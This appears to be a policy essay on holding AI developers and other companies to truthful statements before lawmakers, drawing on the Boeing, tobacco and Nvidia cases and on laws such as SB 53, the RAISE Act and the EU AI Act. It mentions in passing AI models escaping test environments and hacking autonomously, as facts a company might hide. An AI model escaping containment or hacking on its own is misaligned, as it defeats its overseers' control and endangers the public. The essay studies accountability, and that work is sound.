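We start with a 20% chance that the statement was knowingly misleading and convert it to odds, which are easier to update. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so here they are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. For each new piece of evidence, we multiply the odds by the chance of seeing that evidence if the director knew, divided by the chance of seeing it if he didn't. To turn the odds back into a probability, we divide them by one plus the odds.

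A former engineer says she told the director about the escape before he spoke. Suppose a witness like her would come forward in 30% of cases where the director knew and in 10% of cases where he didn't, perhaps because she misremembers the date or resents the company. Her testimony is then three times as likely if he knew as if he didn't.

A legislative aide then says that she overheard the director ask a colleague whether "the thing last week" would come up. He could have meant something else, so her account gets a ratio of only 1.5. The last piece of evidence is an internal note, written before the hearing, in which the security team lists the director among those it had briefed. The note might be wrong about who attended, but it is much more likely to exist if he knew, so its ratio is 10.

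| Evidence | Ratio | Odds | Probability | Probability if the aide only repeats the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 0.25 | 20% | 20% |
| Engineer | 3 | 0.75 | 43% | 43% |
| Aide | 1.5 | 1.125 | 53% | 43% |
| Internal note | 10 | 11.25 | 92% | 88% |

The last column covers the case where the aide overheard nothing and is passing on what the engineer told her. Her account then has a ratio of 1 and leaves the estimate unchanged. Counting it as independent would push the estimate past 50%, and a reporter might start writing "probably". If five people repeated the engineer's story and a reader gave each a ratio of 1.5, the estimate would climb from 43% to 85% without any new evidence.

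Now suppose that Larkfield denies the accusation before anyone finds the note, when the estimate is 53%. If 95% of guilty companies and 99% of innocent ones would deny it, the denial lowers the estimate only to 52%. But suppose Larkfield also produces travel records showing that the director was on a long flight when the engineer says she told him. If such records are ten times as likely if he didn't know, the estimate falls to 10%.

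The conclusion depends heavily on the starting probability, and nobody has counted how often statements like this turn out to be knowingly misleading. The same three pieces of evidence raise a starting probability of 5% to 70%, and one of 50% to 98%. Two people who reach different conclusions should therefore check whether they disagree about the evidence or only about how much they trusted the company beforehand.

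### Boeing: a company's admission and a pilot's acquittal

Documents like the Larkfield note have decided real cases, though not always against the individuals who wrote them. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

Boeing first told a group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides how much training pilots need for a new plane, that MCAS would act only in a rare high-speed manoeuvre. Boeing's engineers later extended MCAS to low speeds. In November 2016 Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the plane, encountered the low-speed version in a simulator. He messaged a colleague, "I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague answered that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told the two of them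 about the change.

If we take the message at face value, Forkner's earlier statements to the FAA were an honest error that ended that day, so what he and Boeing did next matters more. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group by not telling it about the change. The group's report on pilot training omitted MCAS, as did airlines' manuals and training materials. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, and prosecutors deferred the charge of conspiring to defraud the United States.

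The Boeing case answers all five questions for judging an accusation. Boeing had described MCAS to the FAA, the description had become false, and the message was evidence of when Boeing's pilot found out. How MCAS worked was material to pilots' training, and the group relied on what Boeing had told it when it wrote its report.

Prosecutors then tried Forkner for wire fraud. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat. They had also said that in the message he was just complaining about a simulator that didn't work properly. In March 2022 a jury in Texas acquitted him after less than two hours of deliberation.

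The two outcomes are compatible. Prosecutors had to prove Forkner's own intent beyond reasonable doubt, and he had no part in the company's agreement. A company that wants to avoid a trial also has reason to accept an account that blames two employees, and this agreement stated that senior management hadn't facilitated the misconduct. The admission is therefore very good evidence that Boeing misled the FAA, but much weaker evidence about who at Boeing intended to. An accurate report of the case has to include both the message and the acquittal.

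### Tobacco: fraud by companies, no perjury by executives

On 14 April 1994 the chief executives of seven American tobacco companies testified under oath to a House subcommittee. When asked, each said he believed nicotine was not addictive. Within weeks, newspapers reported on internal papers from one of the companies, Brown & Williamson. In a 1963 memo, its general counsel had written that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug".

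The Justice Department investigated but never charged any of the seven executives with perjury. It would have had to prove that a particular man didn't believe what he had said, and a memo that somebody else wrote 31 years earlier couldn't prove that. They could also have argued about the meaning of "addictive", which scientists had defined in different ways over the years.

The government had more success against the companies. In 1999 it sued them under a civil racketeering law, and in August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had committed fraud. In an opinion of more than 1,600 pages, she found that they had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking and the addictiveness of nicotine. The companies appealed, and an appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

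By the time of the trial, lawsuits had forced the industry to release millions of pages of its files, so Judge Kessler could compare what the companies' scientists and lawyers had written privately with what the companies had told the public over half a century. She also applied the civil standard, which required the government to show only that its case was more likely true than not. Her ruling was about the deception of smokers and the public, so it shouldn't be cited as a finding that the executives lied to Congress.

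Committees can avoid part of this problem by asking about facts that records can confirm or contradict, such as "Has anyone at your company reported that this model left its test environment, and when did you first hear of it?" An answer to "Do you believe your model is safe?" is almost impossible to disprove because it describes a belief. The tobacco case also shows why weak evidence against a company shouldn't clear it. Someone who judged the industry in April 1994 on the public evidence would have missed most of what the court later relied on.

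### Nvidia: two witnesses and one conversation

In December 2026 Congress heard two conflicting accounts of a conversation at Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use to train their models. Nvidia had sold chips to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing company that US authorities were investigating on suspicion of diverting chips to China, and later put Megaspeed on its no-sell list. Congressional committees wanted to know when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had learned of the listing and what he knew about the reason for it.

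Huang had a personal stake in the subject. He had been having an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), who, according to the company, was a Megaspeed executive until August 2025. US officials reportedly concluded that she worked for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Sharpe Research's *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026) found no report of any charge against her.

Two House committees questioned Huang under oath on 1 December and Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, the next day. Huang testified to a Senate committee on 3 December.

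| | Huang | Teter |
|---|---|---|
| When Huang learned of the block | At first, that nobody had brought it to his attention; later in the same interview, that he learned "at some point"; to senators, that Teter told him, but he didn't recall when | "Right away", in October 2025 |
| Whether Huang knew the reason | He learned it between his House and Senate appearances | Called the reason "pretty clear", but never said outright that he gave it to Huang |
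| Who was responsible for export compliance | "It would be Tim Teter", and later several people including Teter | "A team and companywide effort" that he oversaw but didn't head |

Representative Brian Mast, a Republican House committee chair, told reporters after Teter's interview that the lawyer had "absolutely" contradicted Huang. Nvidia answered that Teter's testimony "builds upon Jensen's extensive testimony" (Paoletto, 2026, *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang*). Neither transcript was public yet, and *Highlights From Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before Congress* (Wang, 2026) could cite only a committee summary for the contradiction. On the evidence available that week, outsiders could not tell whether Mast or Nvidia was right.

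The committees published Huang's transcript on 4 December and Teter's on 7 December. The two accounts conflict on when Huang knew. Huang told the House, "I didn't know until later, quite a bit later, in fact", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). Teter said of the same decision, "I told him that we should do it, and he accepted it". Huang's later evidence to the Senate, that he couldn't recall when he heard, is easier to reconcile with Teter's account because he may have heard at once. Nvidia is therefore right that parts of the two accounts are consistent, but its statement didn't address the conflict with what Huang told the House.

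The conflict about the reason for the block is weaker than some of the coverage suggested. Teter twice invoked legal privilege, which keeps lawyers' advice confidential, and he may have told Huang of the block without explaining it. A chief executive would usually ask why before approving such a step, but a busy one might not.

Both men know first-hand what was said, since they were the two people in the conversation. Huang has an obvious incentive to distance himself from a decision about Alice Huang's former company. Teter also has an incentive to say he acted firmly and kept his boss informed, because Huang had just named him as the person responsible for export compliance. But Teter still works for Huang, and contradicting him in front of Congress is risky, which makes Teter somewhat more credible on this point.

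Huang's best defence is that he may have forgotten the conversation, which took place about fourteen months before the hearings. Teter conceded that "from time to time" Huang turned out not to know something that Teter thought he knew. Huang also told the House that Megaspeed was a small customer by then. But he told senators that the affair began in late 2024 and ended in late 2025 or early 2026, so it was still going on or had only just ended when Teter blocked the company. As Sharpe Research observes, Megaspeed was no ordinary customer. Huang argued that nobody at Nvidia knew of the affair, so it couldn't have affected whether they told him. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why he would forget.

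The date of the block is disputed. The Commerce and Justice departments put it in June 2025, four months earlier than Teter did. Teter testified that, as far as he knew, neither department had asked Nvidia, and he suggested that officials might have "read it in the reporting". If he is right, both departments were repeating a news story and should count as one source. If the departments are right, either Teter is wrong about a date of which he was "certain" or he has forgotten an earlier block, and in both cases his memory of what he told Huang becomes less reliable too. Nvidia could probably resolve this from the history of the no-sell list.

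The lawmakers have incentives as well. Mast and John Moolenaar, who chairs the other House committee, want Congress to pass export-control legislation by the end of the year, and they chose which excerpts to highlight. Their release, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), leads with Huang's 138 uses of "I do not recall." The number is less damning than it looks, because he answered questions for nearly twelve hours and lawyers ask the same question many times. A better test is whether he could plausibly have forgotten each fact.

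Even so, the lawmakers' descriptions of Teter's interview have held up fairly well. Sharpe Research compared 32 of their statements with the transcript and judged that 12 were confirmed and 14 were right in part or in substance, but not as worded. Three weren't in the transcript, three couldn't be checked, and none was flatly contradicted. In one of the looser statements, Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, reported that Teter had said the person in charge of compliance "really wasn't him". Teter had said, more mildly, that he would characterise his role "a little differently". Anyone who quoted Meeks before 7 December should now quote the transcript.

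Meeks also found it "incredible" that Huang hadn't mentioned Alice Huang asking him for a job at Nvidia, which Teter disclosed. Whether this omission was misleading depends on what he was asked and what else he said, both of which are in the 253-page transcript of his interview.

At the Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied to the American people" to justify selling chips to China, and of having "perhaps lied to government regulators" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Neither charge is about the block. A Justice Department official said that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The official was speaking on the day of the hearing, so this can hardly have been a considered finding about whether the testimony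 was accurate.

A message between Huang and Teter from October 2025 would be the most useful record. It may be hard to find, because Huang routinely deletes his messages, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Innocent people do this too, so the habit isn't evidence of guilt. It would be much more suspicious if he deleted any messages after Senator Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate committee, said at the hearing that he would demand that Nvidia preserve its records. Teter's copies and notes may still exist, as may the compliance team's emails. Nvidia could also waive privilege for this one conversation.

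Even a message that gave the full reason would prove only that Huang once knew it. To show that he knowingly misled the House, an investigator would need evidence that he still remembered it on 1 December. The obvious request would be for the materials he used to prepare for the interview, although Nvidia would probably claim privilege over those too.

### A scale from "unsupported" to "proved"

The scale below rates one charge, that a speaker knowingly misled an official. It doesn't cover whether the statement was material or whether anyone relied on it. The examples return to the Larkfield policy director who told two aides that no Larkfield model could break into computer systems without human help.

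| Rating | Record needed | Larkfield example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | An accusation, without the exact statement or without evidence that it was false or misleading | A rival says that Larkfield "lies to the senate" |
| Arguable | The exact statement and some evidence that it was false or misleading, but the case about what the speaker knew is an inference or one person's contested word | The director's email repeating the claim, and the logs of the four trials in which a model did it |
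| Supported | A record, or two independent first-hand accounts, showing that the statement was false or misleading, plus evidence that the true facts reached the speaker; an innocent explanation is still realistic | The security team's email with the results, which went to him and 59 others |
| Strongly supported | A contemporaneous record that the speaker knew the truth when he spoke, and a reply from the company that doesn't explain it | Minutes of a meeting the day before the briefing, in which he asked about the trials |
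| Proved | An admission that covers knowledge, or a finding on knowledge by a court that heard both sides | The director admits to the committee that he knew |

A writer can say that an official received false information as soon as the record shows it, even if the charge is rated only "arguable". The writer should not use the word "lied" until the charge is at least "strongly supported". A charge can be rated "supported" or higher only if the company has seen the evidence and had a fair chance to answer it. A good answer can lower the rating, so each rating should be dated.

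As of 8 December 2026, the charge that Huang knowingly misled the House was "arguable". His exact words are public and a first-hand witness has contradicted them under oath, but the dispute rests on the two men's memories, and Huang revised his first answer the same day. A message from October 2025 could raise the rating to "supported". Boeing's deception of the FAA is proved by the company's admission, and the tobacco companies' deception of the public is proved to the civil standard. Those two ratings apply to the companies, not to any named employee or executive.

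The opposite accusation, that developers exaggerate danger, can be judged on the same scale. If Senator Moreno means that Dario Amodei doesn't believe his own warnings, the charge is unsupported so far. An internal forecast much lower than the figure Amodei gave publicly would make it arguable. A record from the time of the warnings in which Amodei himself called that figure too high would make it strongly supported.

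## Choosing rules on truthful statements to government

US federal law makes it a crime to lie to officials in some settings, but not in many of the settings where AI developers deal with lawmakers. A lobbyist who misleads a congressional aide in an informal conversation probably commits no federal crime, and neither does a company that misleads a group of lawmakers who wrote to it without a committee's authority. California, New York and the EU have passed laws that fill part of this gap.

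### Perjury and false statements to Congress

A person who willfully makes a material false statement under oath in a federal proceeding commits perjury and faces up to five years in prison. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* notes that the general perjury statute, 18 U.S.C. 1621, has a two-witness requirement, which in practice means that one person's uncorroborated word isn't enough to convict. An insider's testimony therefore couldn't by itself prove that an executive committed perjury before the House, though a message written at the time might supply the corroboration.

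The other main statute, 18 U.S.C. 1001, requires no oath. It covers anyone, including a company, who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. People who deliberately avoid learning the truth count as knowing it. Prosecutors must show that the statement was material, but not that any official relied on it.

Section 1001 is weaker against omissions. A company that conceals a fact breaks this law only if it had a legal duty to disclose that fact. Also, an answer to a fundamentally ambiguous question can't support a conviction for making a false statement.

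The false-statements statute covers only some statements to Congress. A 1995 Supreme Court decision cast doubt on whether it covered Congress at all, and lawmakers restored that coverage, with limits, in the *False Statements Accountability Act of 1996*. The statute now applies to administrative matters, such as payment claims and documents that the law requires people to submit to Congress, and to "any investigation or review" under the authority of a congressional committee, subcommittee, commission or office.

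A lobbyist's chat with an aide about a bill normally fits neither category. The House Judiciary Committee's *Government Accountability Act of 1996* (1996) shows that its members wanted this result. They feared that criminal penalties covering letters and unsworn testimony would discourage people from giving Congress information. In their view, even an inquiry by committee staff at the chairman's direction wasn't an authorised investigation. But Congress loosened the committee's wording before passing the law, so a prosecutor could argue that the law covers a briefing for a formal committee review. An aide who wants this protection should ask the committee to open a formal review and put the questions in its name.

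OpenAI's reply to Representative Casar was probably outside the statute too. He and the other signatories wrote as individual members, and the House Judiciary Committee specifically excluded a member's own inquiry. Their letter also did not legally require OpenAI to disclose the employees' warnings. The same reasoning applies to Jason Kwon's 2024 letter to five senators about the 20% computing pledge. Answers to Senator Hawley's subcommittee are much more likely to be covered, if he opened the investigation under Senate rules.

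The statute applies more broadly to the executive branch than to Congress. A lobbyist who lies to the Commerce Department about a model's abilities may commit a crime, but the same lie to a Senate aide would not be one. Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 letter to President Biden, which claimed that AI was no longer a black box, could have fallen under the statute, but prosecutors would struggle to prove that the signatories knew the claim was false.

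Federal lobbying law doesn't prohibit false statements to aides in meetings either. A knowingly false lobbying report can violate section 1001 because the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbyists to file their reports with Congress. But a lobbyist who tells an aide only falsehoods in a meeting can still file an accurate report about it.

### California's ban on deceiving officials

In California, no lobbyist or lobbying firm may "deceive or attempt to deceive" a state official about a material fact relevant to pending or proposed legislation, under Public.Law's *Government code section 86205*. The ban protects elected officers, agency officials and most legislative staff. A violation doesn't require an oath, a committee inquiry or proof that the official believed the lie.

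But the clause binds only lobbyists and lobbying firms. The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Manual* (2019) treats companies that employ lobbyists as a separate category. Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer told Senator Wiener that SB 1047 would cover anyone who modified a covered model in any way. Even if he had known this was false, the clause wouldn't have applied to him unless he was acting as a lobbyist. The section also forbids lobbyists to create "a fictitious appearance of public favor or disfavor" for a proposed law. A regulator might test this second ban on the Chamber of Commerce's poll, although the Chamber would answer that it had polled real people.

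No published case seems to show the Fair Political Practices Commission punishing a lobbyist for deceiving an official. Its record fine as of 2014, $133,500, was for fundraisers that broke the rules on gifts and campaign donations, according to Capitol Weekly's *Lobbyist faces record $133,500 fine*. A former employee's lawsuit triggered that investigation. In a more recent case, the Commission's *Stipulation, Decision and Order* set a penalty of $1,800 for late lobbying reports. The Commission can prove a report was late from its own files, but a deception case would often depend on two people's memories of a conversation. The ban may still deter some lobbyists, but copying it elsewhere might not lead to enforcement.

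### The new duties on AI developers

| | Whom it covers | Statements | Fault required | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations | About catastrophic risk or its management; for large developers, also about following their own safety framework | None stated, but exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable | $1 million per violation, large developers only | 1 January 2026 |
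| RAISE Act, New York | As in California, except New York universities doing academic research | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Providers of general-purpose models | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the European Commission's formal requests | Intention or negligence | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 |
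| EU AI Act, Article 99(5) | Companies answering national authorities or notified bodies, which check products before sale | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to requests | None stated in the clause | 1% of worldwide annual turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher; smaller companies face lower caps | 2 August 2025 |

The two state bans have the same wording. They cover statements to anyone, so they apply to a private briefing for an aide as well as a published report. A developer would violate them by inventing a dangerous test result to frighten legislators, just as it would by hiding a real one.

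A developer that made a false statement honestly but carelessly can also be liable, because the exception requires both good faith and reasonableness. Neither law specifies who has to prove whether the developer met those requirements. If the state must disprove good faith, it will need much of the evidence that a fraud case would require.

New York's first version forbade developers to "knowingly" make false or materially misleading statements or omissions, and only in documents they produced under the act, according to the National Law Review. Governor Hochul's changes narrowed the act in several ways, but the final ban covers more statements and doesn't require the state to prove knowledge. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes fines "starting at" $1 million, but the enacted text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*,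 makes that the maximum for a first violation.

The bans are much narrower in subject matter than in audience. Catastrophic risk means a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an autonomous cyberattack or serious crime, or a model escaping control. The bans therefore don't cover false statements about jobs, what a bill would do or, in most cases, children's safety. They also don't apply to investors or trade associations.

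Larkfield's false claim that none of its models could break into computers would probably count, since it concerned autonomous hacking. OpenAI's reply to Casar is a harder case, because the state would have to show that the company's account of how it monitored hacking agents was about managing *catastrophic* risk, not just about safety.

Enforcement is another weak point. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. However, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attorney general has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The fines are also small for large developers. The maximum fine for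 a first violation is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a smaller share for most leading developers, which earn far more.

The EU's fines are more likely to deter a large company. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company with €10 billion in turnover could owe €300 million for an incomplete answer, even if it was only negligent. This rule would fit well if the Commission had formally asked whether anyone had warned OpenAI and OpenAI had left the warnings out. But it covers only answers to formal requests, so a company would not face this fine for volunteering something misleading at a meeting. The AI Office also publishes nothing about how often the Commission uses its new powers, according to The Next Web.

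Congress hasn't imposed a comparable duty on AI developers. The best-known pending bill on AI incidents, the AI Kill Switch Act, would allow penalties of up to $20 million a day against a company that refused a shutdown order from the homeland security secretary. Reports about the bill don't mention a duty to be truthful. The bill was still in committee in September and will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

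Federal action could reduce the existing protection. DWT expects the California and New York laws to be prime targets under President Trump's executive order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws. If Congress overrides them, it should decide explicitly whether to keep their bans on false statements.

### What other tools would have caught

| Tool | Where it would have helped | What it would have missed |
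|---|---|---|
| Sworn testimony | Nvidia, where two sworn accounts conflict on a specific fact | Private briefings and OpenAI's letter to Casar |
| Subpoena | The drafts of OpenAI's answer about warnings, and its computing budgets for the 20% pledge | Anything that those who control the committee don't want to investigate |
| Duty to correct | Boeing's outdated description of MCAS to the FAA | Errors that nobody at the company notices |
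| Preservation of records | Jensen Huang's deleted messages | Conversations that nobody wrote down |
| Log of lobbying contacts | The Larkfield briefing, where two aides' notes conflict | False claims in public letters, whose wording is already known |
| Disclosure of funders | OpenAI's child-safety coalition | False claims by a sponsor who gives its name |

The New York City Council hearing of 5 October 2026 shows that even a city can get AI developers to appear by threatening to subpoena them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to appear after Speaker Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Meta had agreed earlier. SpaceXAI replied to a subpoena but sent nobody. A council has to be ready to enforce its subpoenas in court if it wants companies to comply.

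In August, House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson for sworn testimony from the chief executives of the largest AI companies. They had to ask him because members of the minority party can't convene a hearing or issue a subpoena, as The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* explains.

Press coverage of the New York hearing doesn't show whether the council swore in the companies' witnesses. Anyone who wants to cite their answers as sworn testimony should check the start of each panel in the video or in BetaNYC's transcript. If the witnesses were under oath, New York's perjury law would apply rather than the federal one.

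An oath would have added little to the best-known exchange. The headline of Clark (2026), *'I don't know'*, comes from the companies' answers about the chance that their products will kill everyone, and a witness can't be prosecuted for not having an estimate. The companies had also mostly sent policy specialists, who could truthfully say they didn't know about many technical matters. American courts deal with this problem in civil lawsuits by letting one side list topics on which the company must prepare a witness. A council could make the same demand in its subpoena, with topics such as every alert about a model leaving its test environment.

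Rules that require companies to preserve records cost little and make all the other tools more useful. After the Hugging Face incident, 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI keep all its records of the event. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have only a limited preservation rule, under which a developer that redacts part of a published document must keep the full version for five years. A better rule would also cover the notes, test results and drafts behind any factual claim to an official. It would apply from the time the company makes the claim, because the company may have deleted the records by the time somebody complains.

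A contact log could be a short message that the lobbyist sends the aide after a meeting, listing the date, the bill and each factual claim about the company's products. The aide could reply if she remembered the meeting differently. The log should also include any qualifications the lobbyist made to those claims. The European Commission's summary of its March 2023 meeting with OpenAI may have left out such qualifications.

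In rules on disclosing funders, the important choice is where the funder's name must appear. A state form disclosed OpenAI's sponsorship of the child-safety committee, but the coalition's website omitted it. A rule requiring the main funder's name on every letter, email and website would have informed both the member groups and any legislator who saw the list.

### Objections

The House Judiciary Committee made a strong case against broad criminal laws in 1996. It argued that citizens have a constitutional right to speak freely and to petition the government, and that some would stay silent if a mistaken letter could send them to prison. Supporters of a wider law argued that section 1001 had seemed to cover such letters for 40 years without harming Congress, and that prosecutors would use the law with restraint. The committee replied that the law's ambiguity had itself discouraged prosecutions,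 and that people shouldn't have to depend on "the hope of future prosecutorial restraint".

This is a good argument against threatening every constituent with prison, but it is much weaker against civil fines for large companies that misstate facts about their own products. The Supreme Court has also held, in *McDonald v. Smith* (1985), that the right to petition doesn't protect people from liability for defamatory lies in letters to the president. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), it struck down a ban on lying about military medals, but four justices distinguished that ban from laws on perjury and false statements to officials. A duty to correct is less certain to survive in court because it compels a company to speak. Lawmakers can improve its chances by confining it to facts about the company's own products and conduct.

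Companies may also respond by saying less. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk. That would be a serious problem, because officials learned of the summer's AI security incidents mainly from the companies. The evidence so far is mildly reassuring, since OpenAI and Anthropic published long and embarrassing accounts of those incidents when SB 53 had been in force for more than six months. But they might have published even more without the law, and a first large fine could make their lawyers more cautious. SB 53 requires some disclosures, which limits how much companies can withhold. Requiring them to answer formal questions would also help.

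Trade secrets are easier to handle. Both state laws let developers redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. But an official may need the secret to judge whether a statement is true, so a rule should let the official's lawyers or technical staff see it in confidence.

Selective enforcement worries me less as an abstract objection than as a practical problem of design, and the design so far is poor.

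Only the state attorney general can sue under either ban, and in both states the attorney general is elected and may prefer to pursue unpopular companies or political opponents. Lawmakers could require written notice before any lawsuit and published reasons for bringing or dropping a case. They could also let an independent commission bring cases, although California's experience suggests it may not bring many.

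### A sample duty to correct

Neither state ban requires a developer to correct a false statement. A developer that learns more about a safety incident after reporting it "may" file an amended report. New York fines large developers $1,000 a day for leaving false information in a registration statement, but that statement covers matters such as owners, addresses and contacts. New York's new AI office can adopt further reporting rules, so it could perhaps require corrections to incident reports without a new law, but a duty to correct false statements made in lobbying would need legislation.

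The main advantage of such a duty is that it is easier to prove. An investigator wouldn't have to show what a lobbyist knew at the moment he spoke, only that the company knew the truth by a certain date and didn't pass it on. A state could start from this text:

1. A large frontier developer shall correct any statement of fact about its models, safety practices or conduct that it, or a lobbyist it pays, has made to a legislator, a regulator or their staff about a pending bill, rule or inquiry, if the statement was materially false or misleading or has become so. An inquiry includes written questions from an individual legislator.
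2. The developer shall send the correction in writing to everyone who received the statement, within seven days of learning the true facts and, where possible, before any vote or decision.
3. The developer learns a fact when one of its officers learns it, or when anyone who made, prepared or approved the statement does.
4. This duty does not cover opinions, forecasts or interpretations of law.
5. The developer may give trade secrets and security details to the recipient's lawyers in confidence, but shall mention in the correction that it has done so.
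6. The developer shall keep the records behind the statement for five years.
7. A developer that made the statement in good faith and corrects it on time owes no penalty. Nobody may use the correction as evidence that the developer knew the statement was false when it made it.
8. The attorney general may seek a civil penalty of up to 1% of the developer's annual revenue, after giving it written notice and 14 days to respond, and shall publish the reasons for bringing or dropping a case.

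The clause includes the words "or has become so" because of Boeing, whose description of MCAS apparently became false only when engineers changed the software. A clause limited to statements that were false from the start would not have covered this. The added words burden companies, which have to keep track of what they have told officials, so the duty ends when the bill, rule or inquiry does.

The seven-day deadline comes from the Larkfield example. The director briefed the aides on 12 March, and the committee changed the bill on 26 March. If the director already knew about the trials, a correction would have been due by 19 March, before the chair wrote the memo that relied on the director's claim. Under a 14-day deadline, the correction could have arrived as late as the day of the decision.

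The hardest choice is whose knowledge counts. Counting only the speaker's knowledge would give companies a reason to keep their lobbyists ignorant, but if any employee's knowledge counted, a large company could break the law because of something one engineer knew. The sample clause takes a middle course that would have covered the executives at OpenAI who reportedly heard the warnings about monitoring. It has a gap, since Larkfield's director could claim he never opened the security team's email. Lawmakers could close the gap by treating people as knowing whatever is in a report sent to them, but then a busy director would be responsible for every attachment. A better fix might be to require whoever prepares a briefing to ask the relevant technical team first.

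The clause leaves out investors and trade associations. Their worst claims about SB 1047 concerned the text of the bill, which officials could read, and wider coverage would revive the 1996 committee's worries about ordinary petitioners. A developer could exploit this omission by giving its trade association a false test result to repeat. Lawmakers worried about that could extend the clause to any group that got the fact from the developer.

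Forecasts are exempt, so Dario Amodei would not have to correct his 25% estimate if he changed his mind. A claim that a model had escaped its test environment would have to be corrected if the logs showed that it hadn't.

The protection for honest corrections reverses section 1001's approach, which has no safe harbour for people who correct a false statement. It covers only those who made the original statement in good faith, because some companies would otherwise mislead an aide and correct the record a week later. The maximum penalty for a company with $500 million in revenue is $5 million, much higher than in SB 53. Lawmakers who find that excessive could start with a lower maximum for a first violation, but hiding an error should still cost a company more than admitting it.

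## Protecting insiders and informing lawmakers independently

A ban on false statements works only if someone outside the company finds out that a statement was false. Officials can find out from the company's employees, but this depends on whether employees can speak without losing their jobs or savings. Officials can also learn enough about AI themselves to rely less on what the company tells them, which depends on how much outsiders can see without the company's permission.

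### Why staff keep quiet

Employees of AI developers normally sign confidentiality agreements. Companies have good reasons for these, since a leaked test result might reveal a working method of attack. But an agreement can be so broad that a worried engineer can't tell whether her worry is confidential. A non-disparagement agreement restricts her further by forbidding even criticism based on public facts.

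*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Even without such a threat, former employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, so they may depend on its goodwill for years.

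Current employees also have to fear dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of when she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Most of her former colleagues probably can't either, and some may decide it is safer to say nothing.

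The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* covers an earlier dispute over the firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner later said that his supposed leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers. He also said OpenAI had told him that a memo he wrote about security was the reason it was firing him rather than warning him. OpenAI said that the concerns he raised hadn't led to his departure.

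Staff can also feel pressure over what they publish. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over which research the company considered appropriate to publish. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine. If he was right, the staff who brief officials also influenced which of the company's research those officials could read.

### The open letter and the complaint to the SEC

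In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing their concerns. They also said that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because these protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them weren't illegal. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

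The letter, which VentureBeat reprinted in full, asks AI companies to accept four principles:

1. They will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away vested equity because of such criticism.
2. They will set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with those bodies and the public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
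4. They will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Companies were likely to resist the fourth, since it would let employees decide for themselves whether the other channels had failed. OpenAI responded that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

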